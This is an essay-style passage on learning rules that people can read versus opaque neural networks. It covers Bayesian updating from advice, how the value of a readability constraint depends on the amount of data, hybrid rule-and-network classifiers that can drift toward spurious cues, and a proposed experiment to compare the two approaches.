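Suppose the agent thinks that red squares are equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and a friend says "stay away from red". If the friend would be ten times more likely to say this when red squares are deadly, the odds that they are deadly become 10 to 1, without the agent having to touch a red square. A language model estimates how likely the advice would be under each theory. An agent whose knowledge was only in its weights would have no separate theory that the advice could make more probable.

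These successes all involve characters or games that can be described briefly in the system's language. Barnes doubts that people could teach dog breeds as efficiently with words as with pictures, and is even less sure how anyone would write down what a network has learned about protein folding. Adding more text won't help much if the important pattern is a combination of thousands of slight differences.

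Whether it helps to require a short, readable rule probably depends on the amount of data. With only a few examples, the requirement helps a great deal because it excludes a vast number of strange rules. With millions of examples, the data can rule out most of the strange rules, and the requirement may mainly prevent the learner from using real patterns that are hard to describe. A learner limited to readable rules could therefore be better at the kind of learning a new employee does in the first month, but worse at recognising faces.

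A system that combines written rules with neural networks can avoid some of the drawbacks. Its written rule might be "label the dog a husky if it has pointed ears, a thick coat and a wolf-like face", with a network to judge each feature. A person could then correct the rule or teach it to someone else without knowing how the network recognises an ear. But the developer has to monitor how much of the decision depends on the networks. If the network for "wolf-like face" gradually began to respond to snow in the background, the meaning of the rule would change even though its wording stayed the same.

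Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by training a readable learner and an unrestricted network on the same examples with the same computing power. They could do this with ten, a thousand and a million examples, and test both systems on familiar and unfamiliar cases. If the readable learner fell further behind as the data grew, even on unfamiliar cases, the critics would be right about that subject. If it fell behind only on familiar cases, the network's extra accuracy might come from clues like the snow.
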